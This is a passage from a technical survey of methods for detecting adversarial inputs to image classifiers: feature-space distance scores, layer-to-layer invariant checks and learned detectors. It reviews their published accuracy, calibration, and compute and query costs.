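| Attack | Kernel density with the top probability | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 82.3 / 16.2 | 96.3 / 95.4 | 99.6 / 98.9 |
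| DeepFool | 81.1 / 76.8 | 88.5 / 71.9 | 91.6 / 78.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 55.9 / 56.3 | 82.2 / 77.5 | 95.8 / 93.9 |

Mahalanobis also performed best in most of the other comparisons, which covered two networks and three datasets. The paper's introduction gives the 95.8% as a detection rate at 5% false positives, but the results list it as an AUC, so the introduction probably mislabels it. The detection rate at that threshold could be much lower.

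A score's performance also depends heavily on the network and on how the team runs the attacks. In Ma and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, which used a 12-layer network with 84.6% accuracy, LID had an AUC of 82% against the single-step attack and 99% against Carlini-Wagner. In Lee and colleagues' tests, its AUC was nearly 100% against the single-step attack and 82% against Carlini-Wagner. Neither team's experiments isolate the cause of the difference.

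The Mahalanobis distance has lasted well. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) still describes it as a standard score for detecting adversarial inputs in feature space.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

A detector can also check which classes an input's neighbours belong to, instead of how far away they are. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) reason that when a dog photograph is altered so that a network classifies it as a cat, its neighbours must change from dogs to cats somewhere between the pixels and the output.

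Their method stores the activations of every training image at every layer. For a new input, it finds the 75 most similar training images in each layer and reads their labels. An invented example with four layers:

| Layer | Dogs | Cats | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 55 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 70 | 0 |
| Total | 155 | 125 | 20 |

The nonconformity of a label is the number of neighbours that carry a different one. Here it is 145 for "dog" and 175 for "cat". The method compares these numbers with those of clean calibration images, each measured for its correct label. Papernot and McDaniel used 750 such images for digits and house numbers. If 15 of the 750 have a nonconformity of at least 145, "dog" gets a value of 15/750, or 2%. The method predicts the label with the highest value and calls that value the credibility of the prediction. Here the prediction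 is correct, but its credibility is so low that the input looks suspicious.

If new clean images come from the same source as the calibration set, at most about 5% of them should have a credibility of 5% or less. An operator can therefore set a credibility threshold for a chosen false-positive rate without any adversarial images.

Papernot and McDaniel report how often the method recovers the correct label of an adversarial image. Each cell gives the accuracy of the ordinary network and then that of the nearest-neighbour method:

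| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 27.1% / 54.9% | 9.3% / 28.6% | 12.3% / 22.3% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.7% / 16.8% | 4.7% / 17.9% | 6.5% / 13.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.7% / 94.4% | 4.7% / 80.5% | 3.0% / 74.5% |

The Carlini-Wagner images are the easiest to correct, because most of their neighbours in the earlier layers still have the original label. The basic iterative method pushes images further, so they are much harder to correct.

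The evidence on detection is less precise. Papernot and McDaniel show that most adversarial images have a credibility below 50% unless the method recovers the correct label. But by construction, up to half of clean images can also fall below 50%, so this result alone doesn't show that credibility separates the two groups well. Their results on mislabeled data are more persuasive. The method gave some clean test images high credibility for a label other than the recorded one, and several of these images had wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset, such as a handwritten 4 recorded as a 9.

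Inputs that are not attacks can also have low credibility. When the team gave a digit classifier pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the classifier's softmax probability averaged 33%. Lee and colleagues likewise designed the Mahalanobis score to flag unusual inputs of any kind, not only attacks.

### Which parts need adversarial samples?

Most of the map itself comes from clean data, and adversarial samples enter when the builder combines several scores into one:

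| Method | Fitted on clean data | Fitted with adversarial samples |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and dropout uncertainty | Activations of the training images, by class | Logistic regression that combines the two scores |
| LID | Reference batch | Layer weights, number of neighbours |
| Mahalanobis | Class means, shared covariance | Layer weights, size of the pixel step |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | Stored activations, calibration set | None |
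| Random subspace analysis | Class means | None |

Feinman and colleagues call their method oblivious to the attack algorithm. This is true of the two scores but not of the logistic regression, which they trained on images from all four attacks. Someone with no adversarial samples can set a threshold on either score alone, but has to guess which values are suspicious.

That guess can be badly wrong. When Ma and colleagues trained a detector on dropout uncertainty with the single-step attack, it learned to treat high uncertainty as a sign of an adversarial input. Its AUC against the version of the basic iterative method that continues past the boundary was 2.7%, compared with 97.3% after training on that attack. The uncertainty score carried the same information both times, but in the opposite direction. The 16.2% in Lee and colleagues' comparison probably has a similar cause, because that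 detector also uses the classifier's confidence.

*Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina, 2020) describes a detector built without any adversarial samples. The detector computes the mean activations of each class from clean images, then multiplies both these means and the input's activations by a matrix of random numbers, which produces a much shorter vector for each. It finds the class mean nearest to the input in this random subspace, repeats the process with other random matrices, and counts how often the same class is nearest. If the nearest class is "dog" in 41 of 50 subspaces and "cat" in the other nine, the agreement is 82%, and a detector with a threshold of 90% would flag the input.

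The method relies on the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that random projections into enough dimensions can nearly preserve distances. Suppose each squared distance changes by at most 20%. If an input's squared distances to the dog and cat means are 10 and 30, they become 8 to 12 and 24 to 36, so the dog mean is always nearer. If they are 10 and 11, the ranges overlap, and the nearest mean can change from one subspace to the next. The detector therefore looks for inputs that lie about equally far from two classes. It would miss an adversarial input deep inside the wrong cluster, because the nearest mean would be the same in each subspace.

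Drenkow and colleagues report AUCs of 92% to 98% for their method, compared with 30% to 79% for rival methods, including LID and the Mahalanobis detector. They modified these rivals to work without adversarial samples and with only 400 clean images across all classes. The rivals' low scores suggest that the layer weights matter a great deal. But the modifications changed both the type and the amount of data, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from losing the adversarial samples.

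### Layer, neighbourhood and bandwidth

No layer is best for every method. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues found that LID could not separate Carlini-Wagner images from clean ones in the convolutional layers. Separation began in the later, fully connected layers and was strongest in the softmax layer. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often gave better Mahalanobis scores than the final one, including for DeepFool images. Combining the layers' scores with logistic regression removes the need to choose a single layer, because the regression can give a useless layer a weight near zero.

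The strength of the softmax layer matters for black-box access because the layer's output is the vector of class probabilities. A customer who receives exact probabilities could therefore compute this part of LID with a batch of their own clean images. Rounding the probabilities would probably make the calculation fail, because a confident classifier gives clean images of the same class nearly identical probabilities. After rounding to two decimal places, many of the distances would be zero, which would leave the logarithm in the formula undefined.

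For kernel density, the bandwidth determines whether the score says anything at all. The table shows how much one training image adds to the sum in the density formula:

| Distance | σ = 0.5 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.0000001 | 0.85 |

With the small bandwidth, only the closest training images count, so a clean input that falls in a gap between them looks suspicious. With the large one, an input twice as far away scores almost the same. The right value depends on the network and the data. Ma and colleagues chose 3.79 for MNIST, 1.0 for SVHN and 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

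LID was less sensitive to the number of neighbours than kernel density was to the bandwidth. Using too few neighbours makes the estimate noisy, and using too many includes distant points. Batch size also matters, because the nearest 20 images among 1,000 are usually closer than the nearest 20 among 100. Ma and colleagues found that a batch of 1,000 raised the best AUC against Carlini-Wagner images, though it required more computation per input.

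### Distances in many dimensions

All of these methods compare distances, and distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose a layer has *D* activations that vary independently and follow the same normal distribution. The squared distance between two inputs is then a sum of *D* independent terms. Its average grows in proportion to *D*, but its standard deviation grows only with √*D*. Relative to the average, the standard deviation is √(2/*D*):

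| Activations | Standard deviation of the squared distance, relative to its average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% |

With 10,000 independent activations, an input's nearest training image is almost as far away as its farthest, and a tiny change to the input can reorder its neighbours. Ma and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the change needed to alter the expected ranking of neighbours shrinks towards zero as the intrinsic dimension and the number of samples grow.

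Real activations are far from independent, so distances among them are more useful than this calculation suggests. Distances also work better in the last layers, where images of the same class are much closer together than images of different classes. Near and far points are harder to tell apart in the early layers, which had tens of thousands of activations in Papernot and McDaniel's networks and don't yet separate the classes well. Random projection makes distances faster to compute but doesn't restore the contrast between near and far, because it preserves the ratios between distances.

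Another problem with the Mahalanobis distance is that the detector must estimate and invert a covariance matrix, which has 131,328 distinct entries for 512 activations. Lee and colleagues keep the matrix manageable by averaging each channel of a convolutional layer over the whole image, which reduces 64 channels of 32 × 32 values from 65,536 numbers to 64. Averaging discards the position of any disturbance, and a change confined to a small area may disappear.

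The estimated covariance matrix has no inverse when there are fewer images than activations. Drenkow and colleagues' comparison used 400 clean images, too few for a layer with 512 activations, which may have put the Mahalanobis detector at a particular disadvantage. *Revisiting JBShield* uses a common remedy called shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler matrix that is always invertible.

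### When adversarial inputs form clusters of their own

Some evidence contradicts the assumption that adversarial inputs fall outside the clean clusters. In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) trained a network to place each class of handwritten digits around a fixed centre in the last layer. They then used projected gradient descent, with an L∞ limit of 0.3, to move digits of other classes towards a chosen centre. The altered digits formed their own cluster close to that centre, and it overlapped with the clean one. Joe and colleagues conclude that no detector based on distances in this layer can reliably separate the two.

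The altered digits came close to the wrong centre, as expected, because the attack minimised this distance. But Joe and colleagues also found overlaps in an ordinary classifier and in networks with existing defences, including LID and feature squeezing. They show the overlaps in two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which distort distances, so clusters that overlap in a plot may be further apart in the full space. Earlier layers might also separate them. To remove the overlap, they train the network to give adversarial inputs a separate cluster, which changes the protected classifier.

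The network used to create an attack also affects detection. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) made adversarial inputs on one network and used them against another, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. LID computed from the second network's activations was ineffective at detecting them. An attacker without access to the protected classifier may therefore escape a detector that catches attacks computed on the classifier itself.

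## How do detectors use changes from layer to layer?

An input can look normal by distance and density in each layer, yet its activations can change in an unusual way from one layer to the next. For example, a photograph might have activations typical of a dog in one layer and of a cat in the next. Some detectors look for these unusual changes. Others train on labelled examples and learn whatever pattern attacks produce in the activations.

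### A second network that reads the first

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attach a small network to the protected classifier. It reads the activations of one layer and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. They build it in three steps:

1. Train the classifier as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Attack every training image, which gives one clean and one altered copy of each.
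3. Train the small network to tell the two apart.

On CIFAR-10, the detector protected a 32-layer ResNet that labelled 91.3% of clean images correctly. The test set had equal numbers of clean and altered images, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that cut it below 10%.

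The best layer to attach the detector to depended on the attack. A middle layer worked best for the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, possibly because it combines fairly abstract features with full spatial resolution. DeepFool images were easier to detect from a later layer. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) avoids choosing a single layer by attaching a detector to every intermediate layer and combining their results. It reports average accuracies over four attacks of 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another.

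A related detector, SafetyNet, checks which neurons in the late layers are active. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), SafetyNet turns this pattern into a code, and a support vector machine compares it with the codes of training images.

Metzen and colleagues also trained their detector against an attacker who uses the gradients of both the classifier and the detector. This training raised the detector's accuracy against that attacker from near chance to over 70%, but Carlini and Wagner later defeated this type of detector with a stronger attack.

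### Statistics of filter outputs

Each filter in a convolutional layer outputs a small image. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) treat the pixels of that image as a sample and record its minimum, maximum and quartiles. They also measure how far the pixels deviate from the average for clean inputs along each principal component, a direction in which clean data vary.

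They chose these statistics after rejecting a more accurate detector. In a late layer of the VGG-16 network, adversarial images lay in the middle of the clean ones along the two directions in which clean images vary most. But some were 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average along directions in which clean images hardly vary. A classifier that used these minor directions separated adversarial from clean images with over 99% accuracy. However, the minor directions barely affect the label, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove these deviations and keep the wrong label. The same objection may apply to the Mahalanobis distance, which gives the most weight to directions in which clean data vary least.

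The filter statistics feed a cascade, a chain of support vector machines with one stage per convolutional layer. Each stage accepts the inputs that look clearly normal and passes the rest on, along with the statistics collected so far. The cascade flags an input only if no stage accepts it, so its detection rate and false-positive rate are each found by multiplying the stages' rates. If nine stages each pass on 98% of the adversarial inputs they receive, the detection rate is 0.98⁹, or 83%. If each stage also passes on 70% of the clean inputs it receives (an invented number), the false-positive rate is 0.70⁹, or 4%.

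Li and Li tested the cascade on ImageNet photographs altered with L-BFGS, the optimisation method from Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 work:

| Network | Best accuracy from a single layer | Accuracy of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 83.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.1% | 90.7% |

The test set had 5,000 clean and 2,000 adversarial images, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been 71% accurate. The cascade's AUC on AlexNet was 90.7%.

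### Sixty-four neurons chosen at random

In *RAID*, Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020) use individual neurons from anywhere in the network. They compute each neuron's average activation on clean images and on adversarial ones, discard the half with the smallest difference, and choose 64 of the rest at random. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns to separate clean from adversarial inputs using these 64 activations.

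Each cell below gives the detection rate and then the false-positive rate. In every row except the last, the forest was trained and tested on the same attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| DeepFool | 88% / 1% | 87% / 20% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 93% / 5% | 93% / 24% |
| Saliency map attack | 95% / 6% | 93% / 13% |
| All six attacks together | 99% / 16% | 99% / 34% |

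The perfect results for projected gradient descent are weak evidence of how well the detector catches small changes, because the L∞ limit was 0.3, nearly ten times the 8/255 common in tests on colour photographs. The high false-positive rates in the last row probably come from the mix of training data. With six attacks per clean image, the forest was trained on about seven adversarial CIFAR-10 inputs for every clean one, which favours flagging inputs as adversarial.

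Choosing the 64 neurons with the largest differences worked no better overall than choosing neurons at random. Eniser and colleagues suggest that the most responsive neurons tend to react to the same images, so they duplicate one another. Random choice also allows many different detectors. Their pooled version trains 32 forests on different sets of neurons and picks one forest at random for each input, with almost no change in AUC.

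They argue, without testing an attack, that an attacker who knows about the detector would have to fool the whole pool of forests. But all the forests use activations from the same network, so an attack that made those activations resemble those of clean images throughout the network would fool every forest at once.

### Does the learned pattern carry over to other attacks?

Metzen and colleagues tested how well detectors trained on one attack catch others, on ten ImageNet classes with VGG-16 as the classifier. The table gives the detector's accuracy in per cent for three choices of training attack:

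| Tested on | Trained on fast gradient sign | Trained on basic iterative, L2 | Trained on DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 89 | 63 | 89 |
| Basic iterative, L∞ | 84 | 61 | 89 |
| Basic iterative, L2 | 66 | 90 | 87 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 61 | 78 | 81 |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 80 | 69 | 91 |

DeepFool would be the best attack to train on here. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly against other attacks, while those trained on the basic iterative method transferred fairly well. A builder therefore can't assume that a detector trained on one attack will catch the others.

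Eniser and colleagues found an even larger gap between attack norms. On CIFAR-10, RAID's AUC was 95% against L∞ attacks after training on L2 attacks, but only 54% against L2 attacks after training on L∞ attacks.

Metzen and colleagues' detectors also worked reasonably well on adversarial changes larger than those in training, but not on smaller ones. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the same weakness in a similar detector. This suggests training on the smallest changes that fool the classifier, but such training can fail. In one ImageNet test, a detector trained on small L2 changes did no better than chance. Another detector, trained on changes three times as large, detected those same small changes with 78% accuracy, so they did contain a pattern that the first detector had failed to learn.

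### A model for each layer and each step between layers

Neural-network invariant checking (NIC), which Shiqing Ma, Yingqi Liu and colleagues presented in 2019, needs no adversarial samples. It consists of many one-class models. Each of these learns the region that clean data occupy and treats anything outside it as abnormal. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) and Aldahdooh and colleagues describe how the parts fit together:

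1. Run the clean training data through the classifier and store the activations of every hidden layer.
2. For each layer, fit a model of its activation values. This is the value invariant.
3. For each pair of neighbouring layers, fit a model of how activity in the first leads to activity in the second. This is the provenance invariant.
4. Fit one more one-class model to the combined outputs of all the others. It decides whether to flag the input.

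A network with *R* hidden layers needs *R* value models, *R* − 1 provenance models and one joint model, for a total of 2*R*.

The provenance models can catch inputs that the value models miss. Suppose clean images look like dogs in both layers 3 and 4, or like cats in both. An altered photograph that looks like a dog in layer 3 and a cat in layer 4 passes both value models, because each set of activations is common on its own. The provenance model for the two layers flags it, because clean images don't show that combination. Deep *k*-nearest neighbours, by contrast, adds up the neighbours' labels over all layers and ignores the order of the layers.

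A clean image may also violate one or two invariants, so the joint model learns which combinations of outputs are normal. According to *Context-Aware Fuzzing*, NIC detected 92% to 100% of adversarial inputs on many models, but is slow to train and run.

Dense-layer analysis also uses activations from several layers, but learns from adversarial samples. *AdvCheck* (2023) criticises it for needing many such samples and a lot of memory to store the activations.

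### The hypothesis of a few large shifts

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, make a more specific claim about the path of an adversarial input. They propose that the attacker's change grows sharply at a few steps between layers, instead of growing evenly through the network. To measure this, they compare an original *x* with its altered copy *x′*. If *zₖ* is the vector of activations in layer *k* and *Dₖ* is its length, the change in that layer and its growth at the next step are

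*dₖ* = ‖*zₖ*(*x′*) − *zₖ*(*x*)‖² / *Dₖ*

*Aₖ* = *dₖ*₊₁ / *dₖ*

A tiny constant in the second formula prevents division by zero. Suppose the changes in five successive layers are 0.010, 0.012, 0.013, 0.260 and 0.300. The growth factors are then 1.2, 1.1, 20 and 1.2, so the third factor makes up about 85% of their sum.

The team tested the idea on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with four networks for each. They cropped, flipped and added noise to clean images, then set the limit for each step at the mean growth of these images plus three standard deviations. The limit was exceeded at any step by 3.6% of harmlessly altered images, compared with 87.5% of attacked images. On average, the largest growth factor of an attacked image made up 70% of the total.

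Some of this difference may come from the kinds of change being compared. On CIFAR-10, the largest growth usually came at the final step, to the logits. A successful attack has to change the logits, while a crop or flip usually does not change the label. With two of the ImageNet networks, the largest growth usually came at the first step. Cropping and flipping change pixels far more than an attack does, which makes *d*₀ large and the first growth factor small. The results support the hypothesis, but a comparison with harmless changes of the same size would be a stricter test.

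### Two scores for a single input

Growth factors require the original image, so Yun and colleagues base their detector on two scores that need only the input itself.

For the first score, recovery testing, they train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. Suppose an attack gives a dog photograph cat-like activations in the last hidden layer, while an earlier layer still looks like a dog. The reconstruction of that earlier layer will be cat-like too, and its error *eₖ* will be large. The score combines the errors of *n* layers:

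RT = (ln *n* − *H*) · ln(average *eₖ*)

To get *H*, the detector applies softmax to the errors and computes the entropy of the result. The first factor is zero when all errors are equal and grows as they concentrate in one layer:

| Errors in four layers | First factor | Average error | RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.12 | 2 | 0.78 |

In a test on CIFAR-10, the size of the errors mattered more than their concentration. Removing the size factor lowered the average AUC by 10 points, and removing the concentration factor lowered it by 1.

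Recovery testing can't cover the logits, because no later layer exists from which to reconstruct them. The second score, logit-layer testing, fills this gap with an approach similar to feature squeezing. It applies a few image transformations, usually one to six, which the team trains on clean images to change the activations but not the output. For each transformation, the score is

LT = ln(*H* · Δoutput) − ln(Δfeatures)

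Here *H* is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities for the untransformed input. Δoutput is the squared distance between the original label, written as a vector with a single 1, and the probabilities after the transformation. Δfeatures is the average squared change in the activations. In an invented example with two classes and a feature change of 0.5 in both rows:

| Input | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | LT |
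|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.02 | −9.3 |
| Unstable | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.40 | −1.6 |

The detector then ranks each score among those of clean images and converts the rank to a position on a standard normal curve. A score at the clean median becomes 0, and one above 97.7% of clean scores becomes 2. The combined score, RLT, is the sum of the squares of the two converted scores, so an unusually low score also counts as suspicious. In principle, this lets the detector catch inputs whose wrong label is unusually stable, which feature squeezing misses.

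### Calibration on clean images

Yun and colleagues used separate clean images for each stage. On CIFAR-10, they used 40,000 to train the reconstruction networks and transformations, 5,000 to establish the ranks and another 5,000 to set the threshold. With *n* images in the last set and a target false-positive rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For 5,000 images and a target of 5%, that is the 4,751st score.

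If future clean images come from the same source as the calibration images, the false-positive rate is at most 5% on average over possible calibration sets. A particular set can have a higher rate, especially if it is small. With 100 calibration images, the false-positive rate exceeded 8.3% in about one in twenty trials. With 2,500 images, it exceeded 5.8% in the same fraction of trials.

The guarantee fails when the images change. With a threshold set on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the detector flagged 5.2% of brightened clean images, 35% of images with strong random noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Setting a new threshold on images of each kind brought the share of clean images flagged back to about 5%. The new threshold must be considerably higher for pixelated images, and the experiment doesn't measure how many attacks the detector would then miss.

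### Results against unaware attackers

In the main tests, the detectors protected a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. The table gives AUCs as percentages. The LID detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on, and BEYOND compares altered copies of the input in a separate pre-trained network.

| Dataset and attack | RT | LT | RLT | LID | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
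| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 99.93 | 97.50 | 99.85 | 73.61 | 98.89 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 99.99 | 99.60 | 99.99 | 56.33 | 99.16 |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 85.38 | 97.47 | 95.95 | 85.94 | 99.27 |
| ImageNet, fast gradient sign | 94.31 | 96.18 | 97.60 | 99.24 | 97.59 |
| ImageNet, projected gradient descent | 99.99 | 97.89 | 99.99 | 98.09 | 96.26 |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 92.18 | 94.06 | 91.19 | 58.83 | 95.46 |

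Combining the two scores protects against the weakness of either one, but the combined score, RLT, doesn't always beat both. Against Carlini-Wagner images on ImageNet, it did worse than either RT or LT alone. Results on a vision transformer were also lower for some attacks, with RLT's AUC against projected gradient descent at 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and 84.5% on CIFAR-100.

The AUC of 99.99% for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 conflicts with another result in the same paper. At a false-positive rate of 5%, RLT caught 88.9% of AutoAttack images, and at 50% it caught 93.9%. A detector with those rates can't have an AUC above about 96%. The paper gives the same network and attack limit for both tests and doesn't explain the difference. For the other attacks at the same limit of 8/255, RLT caught 84.8% of images from the fast gradient sign method, 90.5% from Carlini-Wagner and 99.3% from projected gradient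 descent, all at a false-positive rate of 5%.

### An attack on the classifier and detector together

Yun and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent on a combined objective, seeking both a wrong label and a low RLT score. The conversion to ranks has no useful gradient, so the attack uses a smooth approximation. With an L∞ limit of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, the attack failed on only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier originally labelled correctly, because they kept their label or the detector flagged them.

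The team tried three weights for the detector's score, and the attack did best at the highest, so a higher weight might do even better. The team acknowledges that stronger attacks remain to be tested.

The detector was more useful with an adversarially trained classifier. In one test, such a classifier withstood 55.9% of attacks on its own and 83.1% with the detector.

### Access and updates

None of these detectors requires retraining the protected classifier, but all need to read its activations:

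| Detector | What it reads for each input | Adversarial samples to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector subnetwork | One layer | Yes |
| Filter-statistics cascade | Convolutional layers, until a stage clears the input | Yes |
| RAID | 64 neurons | Yes |
| NIC | Every hidden layer | No |
| RLT | Several layers, for the input and each transformed copy | No |

Attaching a subnetwork takes the same access as reading activations. The classifier's weights stay frozen, so its owner could export the activations of one layer and run the detector elsewhere. Building a detector can also require gradients, to make adversarial samples or to train RLT's image transformations, though NIC can be built from activations alone.

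Updating the classifier can change what each neuron responds to, even if the owner retrains the same architecture on the same data. RAID's forest would then use the wrong 64 neurons, and RLT's networks would reconstruct activations that the classifier no longer produces.

When the classifier is updated, detectors trained on attacks must be retrained on new adversarial samples made with the updated version. For RAID, the training itself takes under 30 seconds for 10,000 images. NIC needs new one-class models for the classifier's layers and the steps between them, but these can be fitted on clean data alone. For RLT, Yun and colleagues recommend at least a new threshold after any change to the classifier, and new ranks or reconstruction networks after a larger change.

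## What does each kind of detector cost to build and run?

Feature-space detectors tend to take a lot of resources to build and few to run, while black-box detectors tend to be the reverse. Han and colleagues write that white-box detectors often need a lot of computation, but this applies more to training them than to the delay they add to each input. Both kinds also raise false alarms, which can cost more to handle than the computing.

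### Ratings of eight detectors

Aldahdooh and colleagues judged eight detectors on the work needed to build them, the extra storage they use and the delay they add. The eight include DNR, which trains support vector machines on the outputs of several layers, and SFAD, which combines several classifiers trained on the network's features.

| Detector | Work to build | Extra storage | Delay per input |
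|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with dropout uncertainty | High | Very small | Very small |
| LID | Higher still | Very small | Very small |
| Natural-scene statistics | Medium | Very small | None |
| Feature squeezing | Very low | None | Medium |
| MagNet | Medium | Medium | Small |
| DNR | High | High | None |
| SFAD | Medium | High | None |
| NIC | High | High | High |

A delay of "none" means that the detector can work in parallel with the classifier.

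The difficulty of building the detectors limited the survey's own experiments. The team left DNR out of its Tiny-ImageNet tests because training DNR's support vector machines was too complex. It also didn't tune NIC's one-class models or test NIC against attacks made on a substitute network.

Some of the delay ratings are hard to reconcile with other figures. NIC has the worst rating, but the survey reports a running overhead of at most 28% on a ResNet50. Feature squeezing is rated better, although it runs the classifier four times instead of once, adding 300% more computation. Dropout uncertainty's delay is rated very small, but Feinman and colleagues' original version needed 50 runs per input.

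### The work for one input

For detectors that rerun a network, the number of forward passes gives a first estimate of the compute they need. A forward pass is one run of an input through a network, and the first pass in each row below produces the label.

| Detector | Passes through the classifier | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, three squeezers | 4 | Three image filters |
| Random noise, 50 copies | 51 | A small classifier |
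| Leave-one-out spread, CIFAR-10 image | 3,073 | Almost none |
| PID | 1 | One pass through a second network |
| A4D | 1 | One pass through CLIP |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 1 | A matrix product for each class |
| Deep *k*-nearest neighbours | 1 | A search of the training images at every layer |
| Dropout uncertainty, 50 runs | 51 | Almost none |
| RLT, one to six transformations | 2 to 7 | Small reconstruction networks |

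With 512 activations and ten classes, the matrix product takes about 2.6 million multiplications. Comparing the same activations with those of 50,000 training images takes about 25.6 million. Deep *k*-nearest neighbours repeats this comparison at every layer, and some layers have far more activations.

An owner with spare hardware can reduce the delay by running the three squeezed copies at the same time as the original, since the copies don't depend on one another. The total computation is still four times as large. A detector that reads only the input can likewise run alongside the classifier.

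### Measured delays

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* reports the delay of several detectors that use the features of a CLIP-style model. The times are for single CIFAR-10 images on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and include the pass through the image encoder:

| Score | Milliseconds per image | Added to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 5.88 | |
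| Nearest neighbours | 6.01 | 0.13 |
| Mahalanobis | 6.12 | 0.24 |
| Response profile, original image only | 12.83 | 6.95 |
| Response profile, with three altered copies | 29.27 | 23.39 |

Once the encoder has run, searching for neighbours adds 2% to the delay and computing the Mahalanobis distance adds 4%. The paper's own detector measures how an image responds to a bank of text prompts. Each altered copy of the image adds about 5.5 milliseconds, nearly as long as a full pass. According to the paper, passes account for most of the running time, but even without copies the detector takes more than twice as long as the plain probability score. Most of that difference must come from computing the 43 features that describe the response.

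Kaul, Babar and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking on CIFAR-10 in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026). Their own detector compares an image's neighbours in the network's feature space with its neighbours after rounding each pixel to a prime number.

| Detector | Milliseconds per image | Main memory, GB | Graphics memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
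| MagNet | 12 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Prime-number rounding | 120 | 0.62 | 2.04 |
| Mahalanobis | 141 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Feature squeezing needs four passes but was 24 times faster than the team's own detector, which needs one. That detector probably spends most of its time matching the two sets of neighbours. The Mahalanobis detector was 23 times slower here than in the A100 test. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues' full version takes extra passes for its pixel step and scores several layers, while the A100 test scored only the encoder's final output. Differences in hardware and code may also matter. The number of passes therefore predicts delay well only when the passes take longer than everything else.

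Some detectors test inputs in groups. *USAD* (2026) reports that its statistical test takes 0.132 seconds on 50 CIFAR-10 images and 0.772 seconds on 50 ImageNet images, each with a reference set of 50. That is 2.6 and 15.4 milliseconds per image, but an operator must also wait for the group to fill, which takes 4.3 seconds at a million inputs a day.

*AdvScan* (2026) describes a black-box detector that reads the power consumption of the chip running the classifier. On two small microcontrollers, detection took about 2.6 milliseconds. The paper gives this figure both as the total time, including the classifier's run, and as the added delay, so the true overhead could be smaller. The detector can also run in parallel without adding delay, but then the device may act on a wrong label before the alarm. Operators of other detectors can also choose between blocking an input and reporting it later.

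### When queries cost money

A hosted classifier service may bill the customer for each extra pass as a query or count it towards a limit. The next table assumes a million inputs a day, an invented price of $1 per thousand queries and an invented limit of 1,800 queries a minute. At that price, classifying the inputs without any screening costs $1,000 a day.

| Detector | Queries per input | Added bill per day | Inputs per day within the limit |
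|---|---|---|---|
| A4D or PID | 1 | $0 | 2,592,000 |
| Feature squeezing | 4 | $3,000 | 648,000 |
| Random noise, 50 copies | 51 | $50,000 | about 50,800 |
| Leave-one-out spread | 3,073 | $3.07 million | about 840 |

The customer can't use feature-space detectors because it can't read the classifier's activations. Of the remaining detectors, PID and A4D are the cheapest, although the customer has to run a large second network to use them. Feature squeezing was the fastest detector in Kaul and colleagues' test, but here it quadruples the bill and can't keep up with the traffic.

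The classifier's owner pays no query fees, but each pass still uses hardware. If the classifier is large, computing a Mahalanobis score adds a few per cent to the computation needed for classification, while a noise test that classifies 50 noisy copies of an input requires fifty times as much computation as classifying the input once.

### Data and training time

Feature squeezing and PID need only clean images, but PID's default second network also has to be trained. For CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer for 20 epochs.

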